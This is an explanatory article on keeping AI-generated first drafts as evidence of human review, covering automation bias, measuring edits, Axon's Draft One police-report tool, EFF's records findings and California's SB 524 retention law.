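# Keeping AI First Drafts as a Record of Human Review

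## What a kept first draft can and cannot show

In AI-assisted drafting, an AI system writes a text and a person edits it and takes responsibility for it. Police officers use it for incident reports, doctors for notes on patient visits, lawyers for court filings and programmers for code. The person's signature, or its equivalent, makes the text an official record. Later readers, such as a prosecutor, another doctor or an insurer, usually see only this final version, so they cannot tell which sentences the AI wrote or what the person changed. The AI's first draft is the only direct evidence of both, and whether anyone keeps it depends on the software, the employer and sometimes the law.

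### From recording to signature

The work usually begins with a *source record*, the evidence behind the text, such as a body-camera recording, a recorded consultation or a case file. The AI system uses this to produce a *first draft*, its exact output before any person edits it. Someone reads the draft, changes what seems to need changing, and approves, signs, files or merges the result (programmers "merge" new code when they accept it into a shared project), which is the *final version*.

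*How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, describes AI products that draft police reports and differ mainly in their input. Some use facts the officer types in, others use the officer's spoken answers to questions, and the most ambitious use the body-camera recording with no help from the officer. In each case the officer then inspects, edits and signs the draft.

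How much a reviewer can check later depends on the AI's input. An officer in Utah uploaded a recording with a film playing in the background, and reportedly got back a report in which the officer turned into a frog. A reviewer who has the recording can easily find the cause. If the officer had typed in notes instead, a reviewer could compare the draft with the notes but could not tell whether the notes were right.

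A *draft record* is a stored first draft, linked to its final version and to the person who edited it. Some products don't store first drafts. The digital-rights group EFF reported in 2025 that in Draft One, a police tool from Axon, the draft disappears when the officer closes the window. An *audit log* lists events (who generated, signed or deleted a text, and when) but need not include the text. A log might show that an officer generated a draft at 2:02 and signed it at 2:03. That would be grounds for suspicion, but the log could not show whether the officer used that minute to fix the one wrong sentence.

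The final version also doesn't show what part AI played in writing it. Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, and co-authors had 92 police supervisors blindly rate 80 reports from a randomized trial of AI report-writing. The supervisors had been approving reports for almost 22 years on average, but they did no better than chance at guessing which ones involved AI.

To see what an editor did, one needs both texts and a *diff*, a word-by-word or line-by-line comparison of them. Here is an invented sentence from a police report:

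First draft: Mr. Hale said he left the bar at 11 p.m. and walked home alone.

Final version: Mr. Hale said he left the bar at about 10 p.m. and drove home.

Diff: Mr. Hale said he left the bar at **about** ~~11~~ **10** p.m. and ~~walked~~ **drove** home ~~alone~~.

The officer removed the struck-out words and added the bold ones, making two replacements, one insertion and one deletion. The *edit distance*, the number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, is therefore four. (A tool that counts each replacement as a deletion plus an insertion would give six.) Eleven of the draft's 14 words remain.

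The count ignores meaning. The change from "walked" to "drove" may decide whether Mr. Hale faces a drunk-driving charge, but it counts as one word, the same as "about". Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, saw this in real edits. They had 30 beginners write audio description, the spoken narration that tells blind viewers what is happening in a video, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by editing an AI draft. In an origami lesson, correcting "turn the paper 45 degrees" to 90 degrees changes a single number. At the other extreme, editors of the weaker of two kinds of AI draft deleted 664 whole descriptions, 83 percent of which merely repeated a neighbouring one. Edit distance still tracked the time people spent fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.68. It is therefore a usable measure of how much work editors did overall, though a poor measure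 of whether they caught the important errors.

### Automation bias, justified trust and anchoring

The usual worry about signed AI drafts is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it as one otherwise would. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied this tendency in the 1990s among pilots of highly automated aircraft and described two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on the machine's output when it is wrong, and an omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a study of AI-assisted scientific writing, points out that editors can make both errors, by accepting a false sentence or by overlooking whatever the AI overlooked.

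Automation bias can be strong even among experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, highlights an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. The experimenters had made up the suggestions and made 12 of the last 40 wrong, so the drop may be a different size in a working clinic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so there is some hope that a signature helps.

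Accepting a machine's advice is often right. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 experiment, correct computer advice cut prescribing errors by 58.8 percent and incorrect advice raised them by 86.6 percent. Whether prescribers benefit from relying on such a system depends on how often it is wrong and whether they can tell. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, uses "over-reliance" only for accepting incorrect advice. For reliance to be "appropriate" in its terms, people must be able to tell good advice from bad and act on the difference.

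*Unedited acceptance*, signing or filing an AI draft without changing a word, is hard to interpret. If the draft was correct, the first and signed versions will be identical whether the doctor checked every line against the recording or never read the draft.

A *carried-over error*, one that is in both the first draft and the final version, is better evidence, but it isn't proof either. The editor may have looked hard and been mistaken, and might have made the same mistake unaided. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) see a legal difficulty in proving automation bias, which they describe as trusting a system "overly and unjustifiably". The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to stay aware of this bias, but proving that it occurred would require knowing what an unbiased person would have decided, and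 for many decisions nobody can establish that.

Anchoring can affect even an editor who checks the draft, because the editor starts from the draft's wording. One participant in the study by Do and colleagues, editing an AI description of a scene from the animated film *Tangled*, noticed that the draft had left out an action and added "The woman is hiding behind the clothes hanger." The woman is Rapunzel, the main character, but the draft had called her "the woman" throughout, and the editor went on doing so. In a diff, this looks like a conscientious addition, which it was. The anchoring is in the words that stayed the same, and those are weak evidence because many people would have chosen some of them anyway.

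### Six fates of a statement

For an audit, it helps to examine individual statements rather than the document as a whole. Six things can happen to a statement between the first draft and the final version.

| In the first draft | In the final version | In the diff |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Kept | No change |
| Wrong | Corrected | A change |
| Wrong | Carried over | No change |
| Correct | Spoiled by the editor | A change |
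| Missing | Added | An insertion |
| Missing | Still missing | Nothing |

A diff sorts statements into changed and unchanged, and each group can include both good and bad outcomes. Telling them apart requires the source record. Do and colleagues had the videos, so they could make that distinction, and their material includes real examples of nearly all of these outcomes.

All 14 people who edited the better draft of the *Tangled* scene kept its line about Rapunzel wedging a green chair against a door handle, which simply describes what happens on screen. In the origami lesson, participants corrected a fold that was horizontal in the video but diagonal in the draft, but 12 of 13 kept the draft's mistaken 45-degree turn. The drafts came from GPT-4o, a model well behind current ones, and the editors were beginners, so the proportions may not hold for doctors or police officers.

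Experienced police officers missed many problems when they corrected prewritten reports in a Carnegie Mellon University experiment described by the Federation of American Scientists. The reports contained false details, omissions and events in the wrong order. The problems they missed included a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. This was a university exercise, and the officers had no training in editing AI text.

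The clearest case of an editor making things worse is a small change to the AI draft for a cooking video. The draft mentioned fritters with "chili sauce", and one participant changed this to ketchup. The video shows a red sauce but nothing that identifies it. The AI system had taken "chili" from the video's YouTube description, which the editor had never seen. A reviewer with only the video would have marked both versions as unsupported, but one who also had the description would have seen that the draft had some basis and the edit had none. The source record therefore has to include everything the AI system received, which may be more than the recording.

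Comparing a first draft with the final version doesn't reveal something missing from both. The same cooking video displays an instruction to add half a teaspoon of baking powder, which both AI drafts left out. Five of the eight people editing the better draft added it, as did one of the six editing the weaker draft. The other eight people's final versions still lacked it, and an auditor who starts from the diff would have to notice the omission without its help. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation in dentistry and wider healthcare, finds that omissions may be particularly hard for clinicians to catch too, because they have to recognise what is absent.

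### A thousand drafts, by invented numbers

In an invented example, an office signs 1,000 documents drafted by AI in a year, and 50 of the first drafts contain one serious error each. Editors correct 30 of these errors and miss 20. They also introduce 10 serious errors of their own, each in a draft that had none. This leaves 30 wrong final versions, 20 with an error from the AI and 10 with one from the editors. The correction rate is 30 out of 50, or 60 percent, and the share of documents with a serious error falls from 5 percent to 3 percent.

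Suppose the office publishes a single statistic, that its staff edited 70 percent of the drafts. The correction rate could still be anything from zero to 100 percent. All 50 faulty drafts might be among the 300 that nobody changed. They might also be among the 700 that somebody did change, and the editors might have fixed every error, or fixed only the commas and left every error in place. Nor can the edit rate be worked out from the correction rate. Editors could have reached the 60 percent correction rate by changing only 40 drafts, the 30 they corrected and the ten they spoiled, or by changing all 1,000.

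The texts an office keeps determine what a reviewer can work out. If it keeps final versions and source records but no drafts, a patient reviewer can find the 30 wrong documents but cannot tell where the errors came from. Because the reviewer cannot see the 30 other errors that editors corrected, they would conclude that at most 30 of the AI system's 1,000 drafts were faulty, when 50 were.

A reviewer who has the drafts and final versions but no source records can see 700 diffs but cannot tell which ones corrected errors, which introduced them, and which were matters of taste. The 20 errors carried over from the drafts do not appear in the diffs. The reviewer needs the source records to identify the errors, and the drafts to tell whether each one came from the AI or the editor.

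Checking every document against a recording is slow, so a reviewer would check a sample. A random sample of 100 drafts from this office would contain about five serious errors, too few to distinguish a correction rate of 60 percent from one of 30 or 90. Sampling only edited drafts would be worse, because it would miss every error in the drafts that somebody signed unchanged.

### What the person would have written alone

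Even a complete set of records cannot show what a person would have written without the AI system, because the first draft shows only what the system wrote. In the invented office, the draft records would be identical whether the same staff, writing unaided, would have got 45 documents in 1,000 wrong or 15. The actual result of 30 wrong would be good in the first case and bad in the second.

Researchers who study AI advice on simple decisions avoid the problem by asking for the person's own answer first. Under the scheme in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a person over-relies on AI when they switch from a correct initial decision to the AI's wrong advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) likewise uses the initial decision, the AI advice, and the final decision in each case. A draft record has only the last two, so nobody can apply the scheme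 to it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* also notes that even when the initial decision is known, one can infer nothing about reliance if it agrees with the AI's advice.

The other remedy is a control group that writes from scratch. In the baking-powder case, 14 of the 16 people in that group included the instruction, a higher share than among the people editing either draft. This suggests that a draft missing an instruction can make people less likely to include it than if they had written from scratch, though the groups are tiny.

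In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) had 47 participants write about a short story, once with an AI suggestion on screen and once without. They scored every text for its similarity to the suggestion, including texts by people who had never seen it. One score was the number of distinct words the two texts shared, divided by the number of distinct words across both. It averaged 0.108 with the suggestion and 0.093 without. Most of the overlap, then, did not come from seeing the suggestion, since two texts about the same story will share words. An auditor with only the suggestion and the texts of people who saw it could not have known this. The difference was small and the analysis exploratory. Welzel and Vincent call what they measured adoption and reserve "overreliance" for cases where somebody has shown harm.

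AI suggestions can also influence a writer without leaving any shared wording. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,291 sessions in which people wrote short essays on whether social media is good for society. In 829 of the sessions, an assistant deliberately slanted for or against social media offered phrases as people typed. The odds that a topic appeared in an essay were almost four times as high when the writer had seen at least one suggestion on it. They were still 1.65 times as high when counting only the words that participants typed themselves, which a diff would show as the human's own. In separate interviews, some writers said that they had rejected a suggestion and then argued against it, which meant writing about its topic.

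These figures are correlations, and the suggestions partly followed what a writer had already typed, so some of the association would exist even if the suggestions had no influence. Short suggestions from an opinionated assistant also differ from a complete draft of a medical note. Still, the interviews are a reason not to rely on asking signers whether a draft influenced them. The writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed generally felt in full control because they could always change the text.

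A randomized trial like the one Adams and co-authors drew on does give a fair comparison, because chance decides who works with the AI. Supervisors in their study rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy but found no overall difference in quality. These results are averages. A comparison text for one officer's report on one night exists only if the officer wrote an account before seeing the draft. The Federation of American Scientists lists this among the things police departments should settle before they adopt the tools. Writing the account first would take some of the time the tools are supposed to save.

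## Axon's Draft One: police reports whose AI drafts were discarded

Draft One turns body-camera audio into the narrative part of a police report, the officer's account of what happened. Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police, introduced it in April 2024, and hundreds of US departments now use it. *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026) points out that nearly all criminal convictions in the US come from guilty pleas, so the police report is often the main account that decides a case. For well over a year after the launch, Draft One kept no copy of what the AI had written.

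### From body camera to report

When an officer stops recording, the audio uploads automatically to Axon's evidence system, where software transcribes it. About five minutes later, the officer can ask for a draft. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the officer selects one or more recordings, enters the type of incident, the seriousness of any charge and whether there was an arrest, and chooses a length between about 200 and 800 words. A language model then writes a narrative from the transcript and these details.

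The model works from the words and never processes the video. A gesture, a weapon or a bruise appears in the draft only if somebody mentioned it, so Axon advises officers to describe aloud what they see and to repeat what people tell them. Speech-recognition software can transcribe words incorrectly or make them up, and the language model can then add its own mistakes, as the civil-liberties group ACLU (2024) warned. Even a perfect transcript may be ambiguous. EFF gives the example of a suspect who says "yeah" throughout a conversation to show that they are listening, which a draft might turn into agreement or a confession.

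The officer can also type or dictate extra details before generating the draft, and the model works them into the narrative. Axon doesn't store these notes, and its log records only that the officer supplied some. If the draft says a suspect clenched his fists but nobody mentions fists on the recording, an auditor can't tell whether the model invented the detail or the officer supplied it. Even when the first draft survives, nothing else in the system can replace the missing notes.

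The officer previews the draft, then discards it or inserts it into an editing window. Axon's own records system, which some departments use, saves the report as the officer works. In departments that use another company's system, the officer copies the edited text from a browser tab into the report, and closing the tab erases the draft. A police spokesman in Aurora, Colorado, told the Denver newspaper Westword that officers there typically paste the draft into a Word document and edit it there. Axon's software could not have recorded those edits.

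### What EFF found in the records

In spring 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) sent public-records requests to dozens of agencies that it believed were using Draft One. It asked for police reports, audit logs, software settings, contracts, training materials, evaluations and emails with Axon. EFF published its findings that July.

Some agencies could not identify which of their reports AI had helped write. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, one of Axon's most heavily promoted customers, replied that such reports were "not searchable". The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, requires officers to leave a disclosure at the bottom of each such report, so it was able to search for the words "Draft One" and found more than 3,000 reports from December 2024 to March 2025. EFF writes that it cut its request to ten reports because the estimated fees for copies were so high.

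The audit logs recorded three kinds of event: an officer requested a draft, signed the acknowledgement that goes with it, or changed the program's settings. A log from the police in Bishop, California, for example, shows that one officer requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement on 6 February 2025, but it contains none of the report's text. Administrators could export the log for one officer or one piece of evidence, but not a list for the whole force. Axon had such a list in its internal tracking, and exported the data when the police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to find their AI-assisted reports for a journalist. Axon's 2026 guide describes a usage report that covers all of a department's officers, so a department can now find out who uses Draft One and how often.

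Readers cannot tell from the remaining records whether the officer or the model wrote a particular sentence. Suppose a signed report says "the subject made a threatening gesture", another of EFF's examples. The officer may have added it, since the model cannot see gestures, but the model could also have inferred it from something the officer shouted or taken it from the officer's notes. The disclosure covers the report as a whole, the log has only times and names, and no earlier version exists to compare, so only the officer's memory is left. Running the recording through Draft One again would not settle the question, because the notes are gone and the model may have changed since or may word things differently on a second attempt.

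EFF later explained that, without the AI's draft, an officer whose trial testimony contradicts the report could blame the AI for the contradictory passage, and nobody could easily disprove it. An honest officer who overlooked a false sentence written by the AI would also have no way to prove where it came from.

### Why Axon did not store the drafts

At a roundtable about Draft One, someone asked Axon's senior principal product manager for generative AI whether users could later see which parts of a report the AI had suggested. He replied that Axon did not store the original draft, "and that's by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police customers and attorneys' offices. He presented this as a benefit to customers, who would not have to worry about extra copies.

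A stored draft is one more document for police and prosecutors to find, review and disclose, which means handing it over to the other side in a case. Defence lawyers can then ask about every difference between the draft and the signed report. Many of those questions would be about wording and would waste time. But a difference might also show that the officer had added the one sentence that justified a search, and disclosure exists so that the defence can ask about changes like that.

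Axon also argues that discarding drafts is nothing new, since police have always kept only the final report. Its director of strategic relationships for Axon Justice compared Draft One to a word processor, arguing that nobody requires officers to save every version of a report they are rewriting. EFF replies that an officer using a word processor is one author making one record, whereas Draft One involves two parties, Axon and the officer. On this view, there are two records, the version Axon's system sent to the officer and the version the officer edited.

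EFF seems to have the stronger argument, at least about the first draft. The word-processor comparison is fair for the officer's successive edits, which are one person's changes of mind, but not for the AI's first draft, whose contents the officer did not write and cannot explain. Keeping that one draft is also much less demanding than keeping every version. Axon has since responded to laws such as California's by building a feature, off by default, that keeps the first draft.

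When EFF published its findings, an Axon spokesperson told Ars Technica that Draft One had a range of safeguards, including "mandatory human decision-making at crucial points" (*Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*). The loss of the drafts would matter less if these safeguards could show that officers check them.

### Blanks, squirrels and signatures

Where the audio lacks something the narrative needs, Draft One puts in a blank marked [INSERT]. An officer who tries to submit the report with a blank in it gets an error message. This is a sensible way to ask for missing facts, and it probably keeps the model from inventing some of them. But the officer can clear a blank by deleting it, and a completed one shows only that the officer reached that point in the text. The sentences on either side may be wrong, and no brackets draw attention to them.

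Departments can also have Draft One plant absurd errors, which the officer must remove before copying or submitting the report. One of Axon's examples is a sentence about an international spy network that turns out to be "a group of highly trained squirrels". The planted errors catch officers who don't read the draft at all but not those who skim it, because squirrels stand out in a police report. The made-up knife that officers missed in the Carnegie Mellon exercise is a detail readers would expect to find there.

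Believable planted errors would test checking better, and researchers use them in experiments. Axon has a good reason to keep them out of real reports, because a missed error could help convict someone. Its software has failed in a related way before. Axon told the police in Frederick about a bug that had at least three times let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting unread drafts.

Officers type their name under an acknowledgement before copying or submitting the text, although they can copy up to half of a draft, 250 characters at a time, before they have to sign. By default, the officer affirms that they have reviewed the report in detail, made any necessary edits, believe it to be an accurate account of their recollection and are willing to testify to it. Departments can rewrite this statement, and the log keeps the full text of whatever the officer signed. The signature establishes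 who is responsible for the report, but it is weak evidence that the officer checked it, because someone who has read nothing can type a name just as easily.

The default statement refers to the officer's recollection, not the recording. An officer who has just read a fluent account of the incident may remember it partly as the account describes it. The ACLU lists this contamination of memory among the problems it considers unsolvable even in theory. Comparing the text with the recording would help, and Draft One displays the transcript and the evidence beside the text. But when a department creates a new user role, Axon's default lets people in that role generate drafts and read transcripts but not play the recordings. Until an administrator changes this, they can check a draft only against a transcript that may contain the same transcription errors.

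### Why a minimum number of changes measures activity

The remaining safeguard seems closest to a measurement of human review. A department can require officers to change at least 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent of a draft's words before they copy or submit it. It can also make the figure a recommendation, so that officers see a message but may continue anyway. Fradella and White report that officers in a pilot in Warren, Michigan, had to write as little as 10 percent of the narrative themselves.

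The result depends on what counts as a change. Under Axon's rules, deleting words or moving them unchanged counts, as does replacing an [INSERT] blank with typed text. Removing an absurdity planted in the draft doesn't count, nor does deleting an [INSERT] blank without replacing it.

In a hypothetical 400-word draft, a 10 percent threshold would require an officer to change 40 words. One officer moves a 40-word paragraph from the beginning to the end and passes without changing any facts. Another fills five blanks with eight words each and also passes, perhaps without reading the text between them. A third spends 20 minutes comparing the draft with the recording and finds one mistake, which is that the driver "walked" to the car in the draft but ran to it in the video. Correcting this changes one word, or 0.25 percent of the draft, so the program blocks the report. This officer, the most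 careful of the three, now has to change 39 more words that were already right, and some of those changes could make the report worse.

A threshold guarantees that nobody submits a draft untouched, and a high one ensures that a fair amount of the wording or its order is the officer's, but officers can make these changes without checking the draft. The threshold works less well as drafts improve, because officers have to make changes even when there are no mistakes to fix. If a department raised the threshold to 40 percent, officers would edit more and might take more care, but the department could not tell from the percentage whether they had taken more care.

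To enforce a threshold, the program has to compare the officer's text with the AI's, and an auditor would want the same comparison. But while Axon stored no drafts, the AI's text was lost after the program compared the two. The log entries that Axon lists also don't include the percentage of words an officer changed.

The log is more useful for checking a different safeguard. By default, Draft One blocks requests for reports about felonies or arrests, though departments can lift the restriction. For each request, the log records the incident type, the charge level and whether the officer reported an arrest, so a supervisor can see when a request was blocked and whether the officer then entered different details to get a draft.

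### Departments that switched safeguards off

Most of these protections are optional settings. In 2025 the journalist Tekendra Parmar reported in Mother Jones, citing government documents, that police agencies had quietly turned off tools that identify which reports AI wrote. Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025), a public-radio interview with Parmar, adds that many departments trying out Draft One were not disclosing its use. Prosecutors and defence lawyers might therefore not know that a report began as an AI draft.

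According to EFF's records, a sergeant in Frederick told Axon that the department could identify its AI-assisted reports while automatic disclosure was on, but not after it decided to turn disclosure off. A lawyer who doesn't know that AI drafted a report has no reason to ask the officer about it, request the log or watch the recording with particular care. Turning off the squirrels does much less damage because they prove so little.

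Prosecutors who want to limit AI-written reports also depend on police disclosing them. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, decided not to accept any police narrative produced with AI assistance. But in the study by Adams and co-authors, experienced supervisors could not tell AI-assisted reports from others, so a prosecutor reading an undisclosed one would probably not notice either. In November 2026, prosecutors in Maricopa County, Arizona, emailed police agencies about disclosing AI use in their narratives (Grigg, 2026, *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*).

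Axon's agency log records who changed a setting and how, so an auditor could use it to find the date a department turned off a safeguard. The log would not show whether officers became less careful afterwards, so the auditor would also need drafts and final reports from before and after the change.

### Did review take up the time the AI saved?

Departments mostly bought Draft One to save time. Axon advertised it with a testimonial from the police in Fort Collins, Colorado, who said it had cut report-writing time by 82 percent. Proof News reports in *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?* that the criminologist Ian Adams considered this figure "flimsy" because it came from officers' own estimates.

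In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) tested the claim in a randomized trial with the police in Manchester, New Hampshire, where Barter is a lieutenant. They assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write as usual. They used the department's records system to measure the time from opening to submission for each of 755 reports, and found no significant difference between the groups. A wider comparison of 6,084 reports over a year gave the same result.

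The trial's main estimate is too imprecise to be very informative by itself. Reports in the AI group took about 30 minutes less on average, but the standard error was 40 minutes because times varied enormously and some reports evidently stayed open for many hours. The analysis of the 732 reports that took under four hours is more informative. Those reports took about 51 minutes without AI and two minutes longer with it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly six minutes faster to ten minutes slower. An 82 percent saving would have been more than 40 minutes, far outside that interval.

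However, Adams and colleagues timed the whole report, and the AI writes only the narrative. Officers also have to enter details of every person and piece of evidence, and many already used templates for common incidents. The AI may have saved a few minutes on the narrative, too few to show in the total time. The trial also dates from 2024, when Draft One ran on GPT-4, a model far behind today's. Better drafts might need less correction, but the data entry would take just as long.

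A police sergeant in Heber City, Utah, said that AI report-writing saved him six to eight hours a week, according to Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026). The trial measured an average in another department, so he may be right about his own time savings. But his figure, like the one from Fort Collins, is an officer's own estimate, which is weaker evidence than timestamps.

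The police in Anchorage, Alaska, ended a three-month trial without adopting Draft One. EFF reports that their deputy chief said reviewing the drafts had reduced the time saved. This is fairly good news about automation bias, because it suggests that officers in Anchorage were reading what they signed. It also makes large time savings elsewhere hard to interpret, since they might come from excellent drafts or from officers who barely look at them, and the timestamps would be the same in both cases.

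Adams and colleagues measured only time, so their trial contains no evidence about errors. To count errors, they would have needed the first drafts and the recordings. Researchers did have AI outputs to examine when they evaluated a different tool at Hertfordshire Constabulary in England. The tool turned video-recorded interviews with victims of domestic abuse into witness statements. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* describes statements that were less readable than those officers wrote, and some that contained details the AI had made up (hallucinations).

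### Errors that came to light

The known errors in AI police drafts are the ones somebody noticed and talked about, so they can show what a kept draft would have added but not how common errors are.

The police report in which an officer turned into a frog came from Heber City, and the film playing in the background was Disney's *The Princess and the Frog*. The local station FOX 13 attributed the report to Draft One, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026), a blog essay. The department was also trying a rival product, Code Four, at the time. A kept draft would have exposed this error, but reading the report was enough to catch it. The draft would have been more useful for finding less obvious errors of this kind. If the film had been a crime drama, a line of dialogue could have been recorded as a threat from somebody in the room, and the wording would not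 have revealed the mistake. SmarterArticles makes a similar point with an invented pair of reports, in which a suspect reaches either "toward" his waistband or "into" it. The second could justify a shooting, and a tired reviewer could easily miss the difference.

The errors in Lafayette involved a simpler Axon product, Form One, which fills in the fields of a report, such as names and addresses. Forbes obtained officers' emails about a seven-month test, and Techdirt quotes from the Forbes account. Form One got names and licence plates wrong even when people had stated them clearly on camera. One officer wrote that a form he used to complete in 30 seconds now took three minutes. Axon replied that Lafayette had received early access to the tool.

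Stored first drafts would have worked well here. An officer has no stylistic reason to change a licence plate, so almost every change would mark an error by the machine or, occasionally, by the officer. Counting these changes would have given the department a minimum error rate for each field within days. Finding the mistakes that officers failed to correct would still have required the footage. Instead, the public has a set of emailed complaints, which are convincing evidence of annoyance but don't give an error rate.

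The most serious known error comes from Australia, where police were testing Draft One on a past case. ABC News reported it in October 2026, and Fradella and White recount it. The AI's narrative stated that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. According to the officer who reviewed the body-camera footage, the woman said in it that there had been "no threats or anything like that".

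The officer found this error by going back to the footage. Reading the draft alone would not have revealed it, because a past threat is plausible in a report about a hidden gun. In a live case, if an officer had corrected the sentence and the draft had been erased, the report would have been accurate but there would have been no record that the AI had reversed what a witness said. If the officer had missed the error, they would have signed a false allegation. Anyone who later watched the footage could have discovered that the allegation was false, but they would have needed the first draft to tell whether the AI or the officer had introduced it.

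## California's requirement to keep the first draft of a police report

Since 1 January 2026, California police agencies have had to keep the AI's first draft of any report that officers write with tools such as Draft One. Governor Gavin Newsom signed this requirement into law as SB 524 on 10 October 2025, three months after EFF published its findings about Draft One's missing drafts. The bill added section 13663 to the California Penal Code. That section also covers disclosure, signatures, logs and what vendors may do with police data. A few of its phrases determine how much a later reader can learn from the draft.

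### What the statute requires

Every law enforcement agency must have a policy requiring each AI-assisted report to name every AI program the officer used and include the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." This notice can go on every page or in the body of the text, as long as readers will easily see it. Draft One can insert a notice as a header or footer, but officers can delete it before they submit the report, so a department that relies on this feature also needs someone to check that the notice is still there.

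The officer who prepared the report must sign it, verifying that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct. This goes further than Draft One's default acknowledgement, which refers only to the officer's recollection. A California department can rewrite Axon's wording or have officers sign in its own records system. The second option is safer because officers can keep editing the text after they copy it out of Axon's window.

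The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the "official report", the statute's name for the signed final version. The statute defines a first draft as "the initial document or narrative produced solely by artificial intelligence".

For the same period, the agency must keep an audit trail that identifies who used AI to create the report and which video and audio recordings went into it, if any. With the draft, the report and the audit trail, a defence lawyer should be able to find the right recording and check a disputed sentence against it. However, section 13663 does not require the agency to keep the recording for as long as the report. If a department deletes footage after two years and reports after ten, it will keep the audit trail for eight years after the recording is gone.

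Companies that supply the AI may not share, sell or otherwise use the information police give them, except for the agency's purposes or under a court order. This limit came from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Its analysis, *SB 524* (2025), raised the possibility that vendors might use body-camera data to train facial recognition or other surveillance tools, though the committee had no evidence that any report-writing company was doing this. The final law does let vendors access the data for troubleshooting, reducing bias, improving accuracy or refining the system. Pairs of first drafts and signed reports would be very useful for that, since many of the differences between them would reveal mistakes in the draft. It is unclear whether "system refinement" includes training a new model on these pairs.

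The section applies only to AI systems that draft narratives from body-camera or in-car recordings, or that turn an officer's dictated report into a narrative. *SB 524*, by the law firm AWAttorneys, points out that it does not cover every use of AI. On a literal reading, it does not cover a general chatbot that an officer asks to turn typed notes into a report, although a chatbot could invent facts just as easily. Draft One can also write a report from typed notes alone. The law probably covers it even then, because the definition depends on what the system does in general, not on what the officer gave it for a particular report.

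### From "all drafts" to the first draft

Senator Jesse Arreguín originally proposed much wider duties. The bill he introduced in February, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 524* (2025), would have required agencies to keep all drafts created before the final report and make them readily accessible. It also would have required the software to save every change the officer made, and the audit log to identify the person who used the AI and anyone who changed the report. An amended text that the California Legislature published in March still included all these duties.

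By the time the Senate passed the bill on 3 June, agencies had to keep only the first draft. The log still had to record who made changes, according to a summary on the tracking site BillTrack50. The Assembly then removed that requirement too. The privacy committee's summary of the 25 June text mentions only the AI user and the recordings, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, in *SB 524* (2025), lists the narrower log among the Assembly's amendments. A late amendment, included in the Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Preliminary Results* (2025) from 29 August, made the bill stricter by requiring agencies to keep the log for as long as the report.

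If only one officer edits the draft, an auditor loses little from the narrowing, because a diff still shows all of that officer's edits except those they later reversed. The auditor loses more when several people edit. Suppose an AI draft states that a man "looked around" as an officer approached. The officer leaves this unchanged, but a sergeant who was never at the scene changes it to "looked for a way to escape", and the officer signs. An auditor can tell from the two surviving texts that somebody changed the words. Under the original bill, the log would also have identified the sergeant.

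Some summaries of SB 524 still describe the wider duties. In November 2025, the law firm LCW wrote in *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* that agencies must keep all drafts and log who made edits. The confusion is understandable, because even the Assembly's floor analysis of the September text, published as the California Legislature's *SB 524* (2025), reprinted letters from both sides that described duties the bill no longer contained. A department that followed LCW's summary would keep more than the law requires, which is safer than keeping too little.

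### What the police associations objected to

The California Public Defenders Association, whose members represent defendants who cannot afford a lawyer, sponsored the bill. The association argued that prosecutors usually rely almost entirely on police reports when they file charges, so everyone in a case should know when AI helped write one. Kate Chatfield, its executive director, said in a press release from Senator Jesse Arreguín, *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI*, that police narratives too often become "the default truth".

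The privacy committee cited an error by a medical AI tool to show that these systems make inferences as well as transcribe speech. According to a healthcare worker's testimony, an HIV-positive patient mentioned pine needles in their yard, and the AI described the patient as an intravenous drug user. In a police case, a recording would reveal a mistake like this, and a saved first draft would show that the AI made it.

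The public defenders also told lawmakers that agencies would only need to make "an adjustment to the program's settings". This was roughly true of the disclosure notice and the audit log, but not of the first draft, which Draft One did not store at the time. EFF, which supported the bill, said Axon would have to redesign the tool. Axon has since added a retention setting, so the public defenders' claim is now closer to the truth.

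The California Police Chiefs Association and the Peace Officers Research Association of California (PORAC) opposed the bill. PORAC objected that agencies would have to pay for storage, training and officers' time without extra funding. Storage is the weakest part of this objection. An 800-word draft is about five kilobytes as plain text, so 100,000 drafts would fit in half a gigabyte, less than an hour of body-camera video usually takes up.

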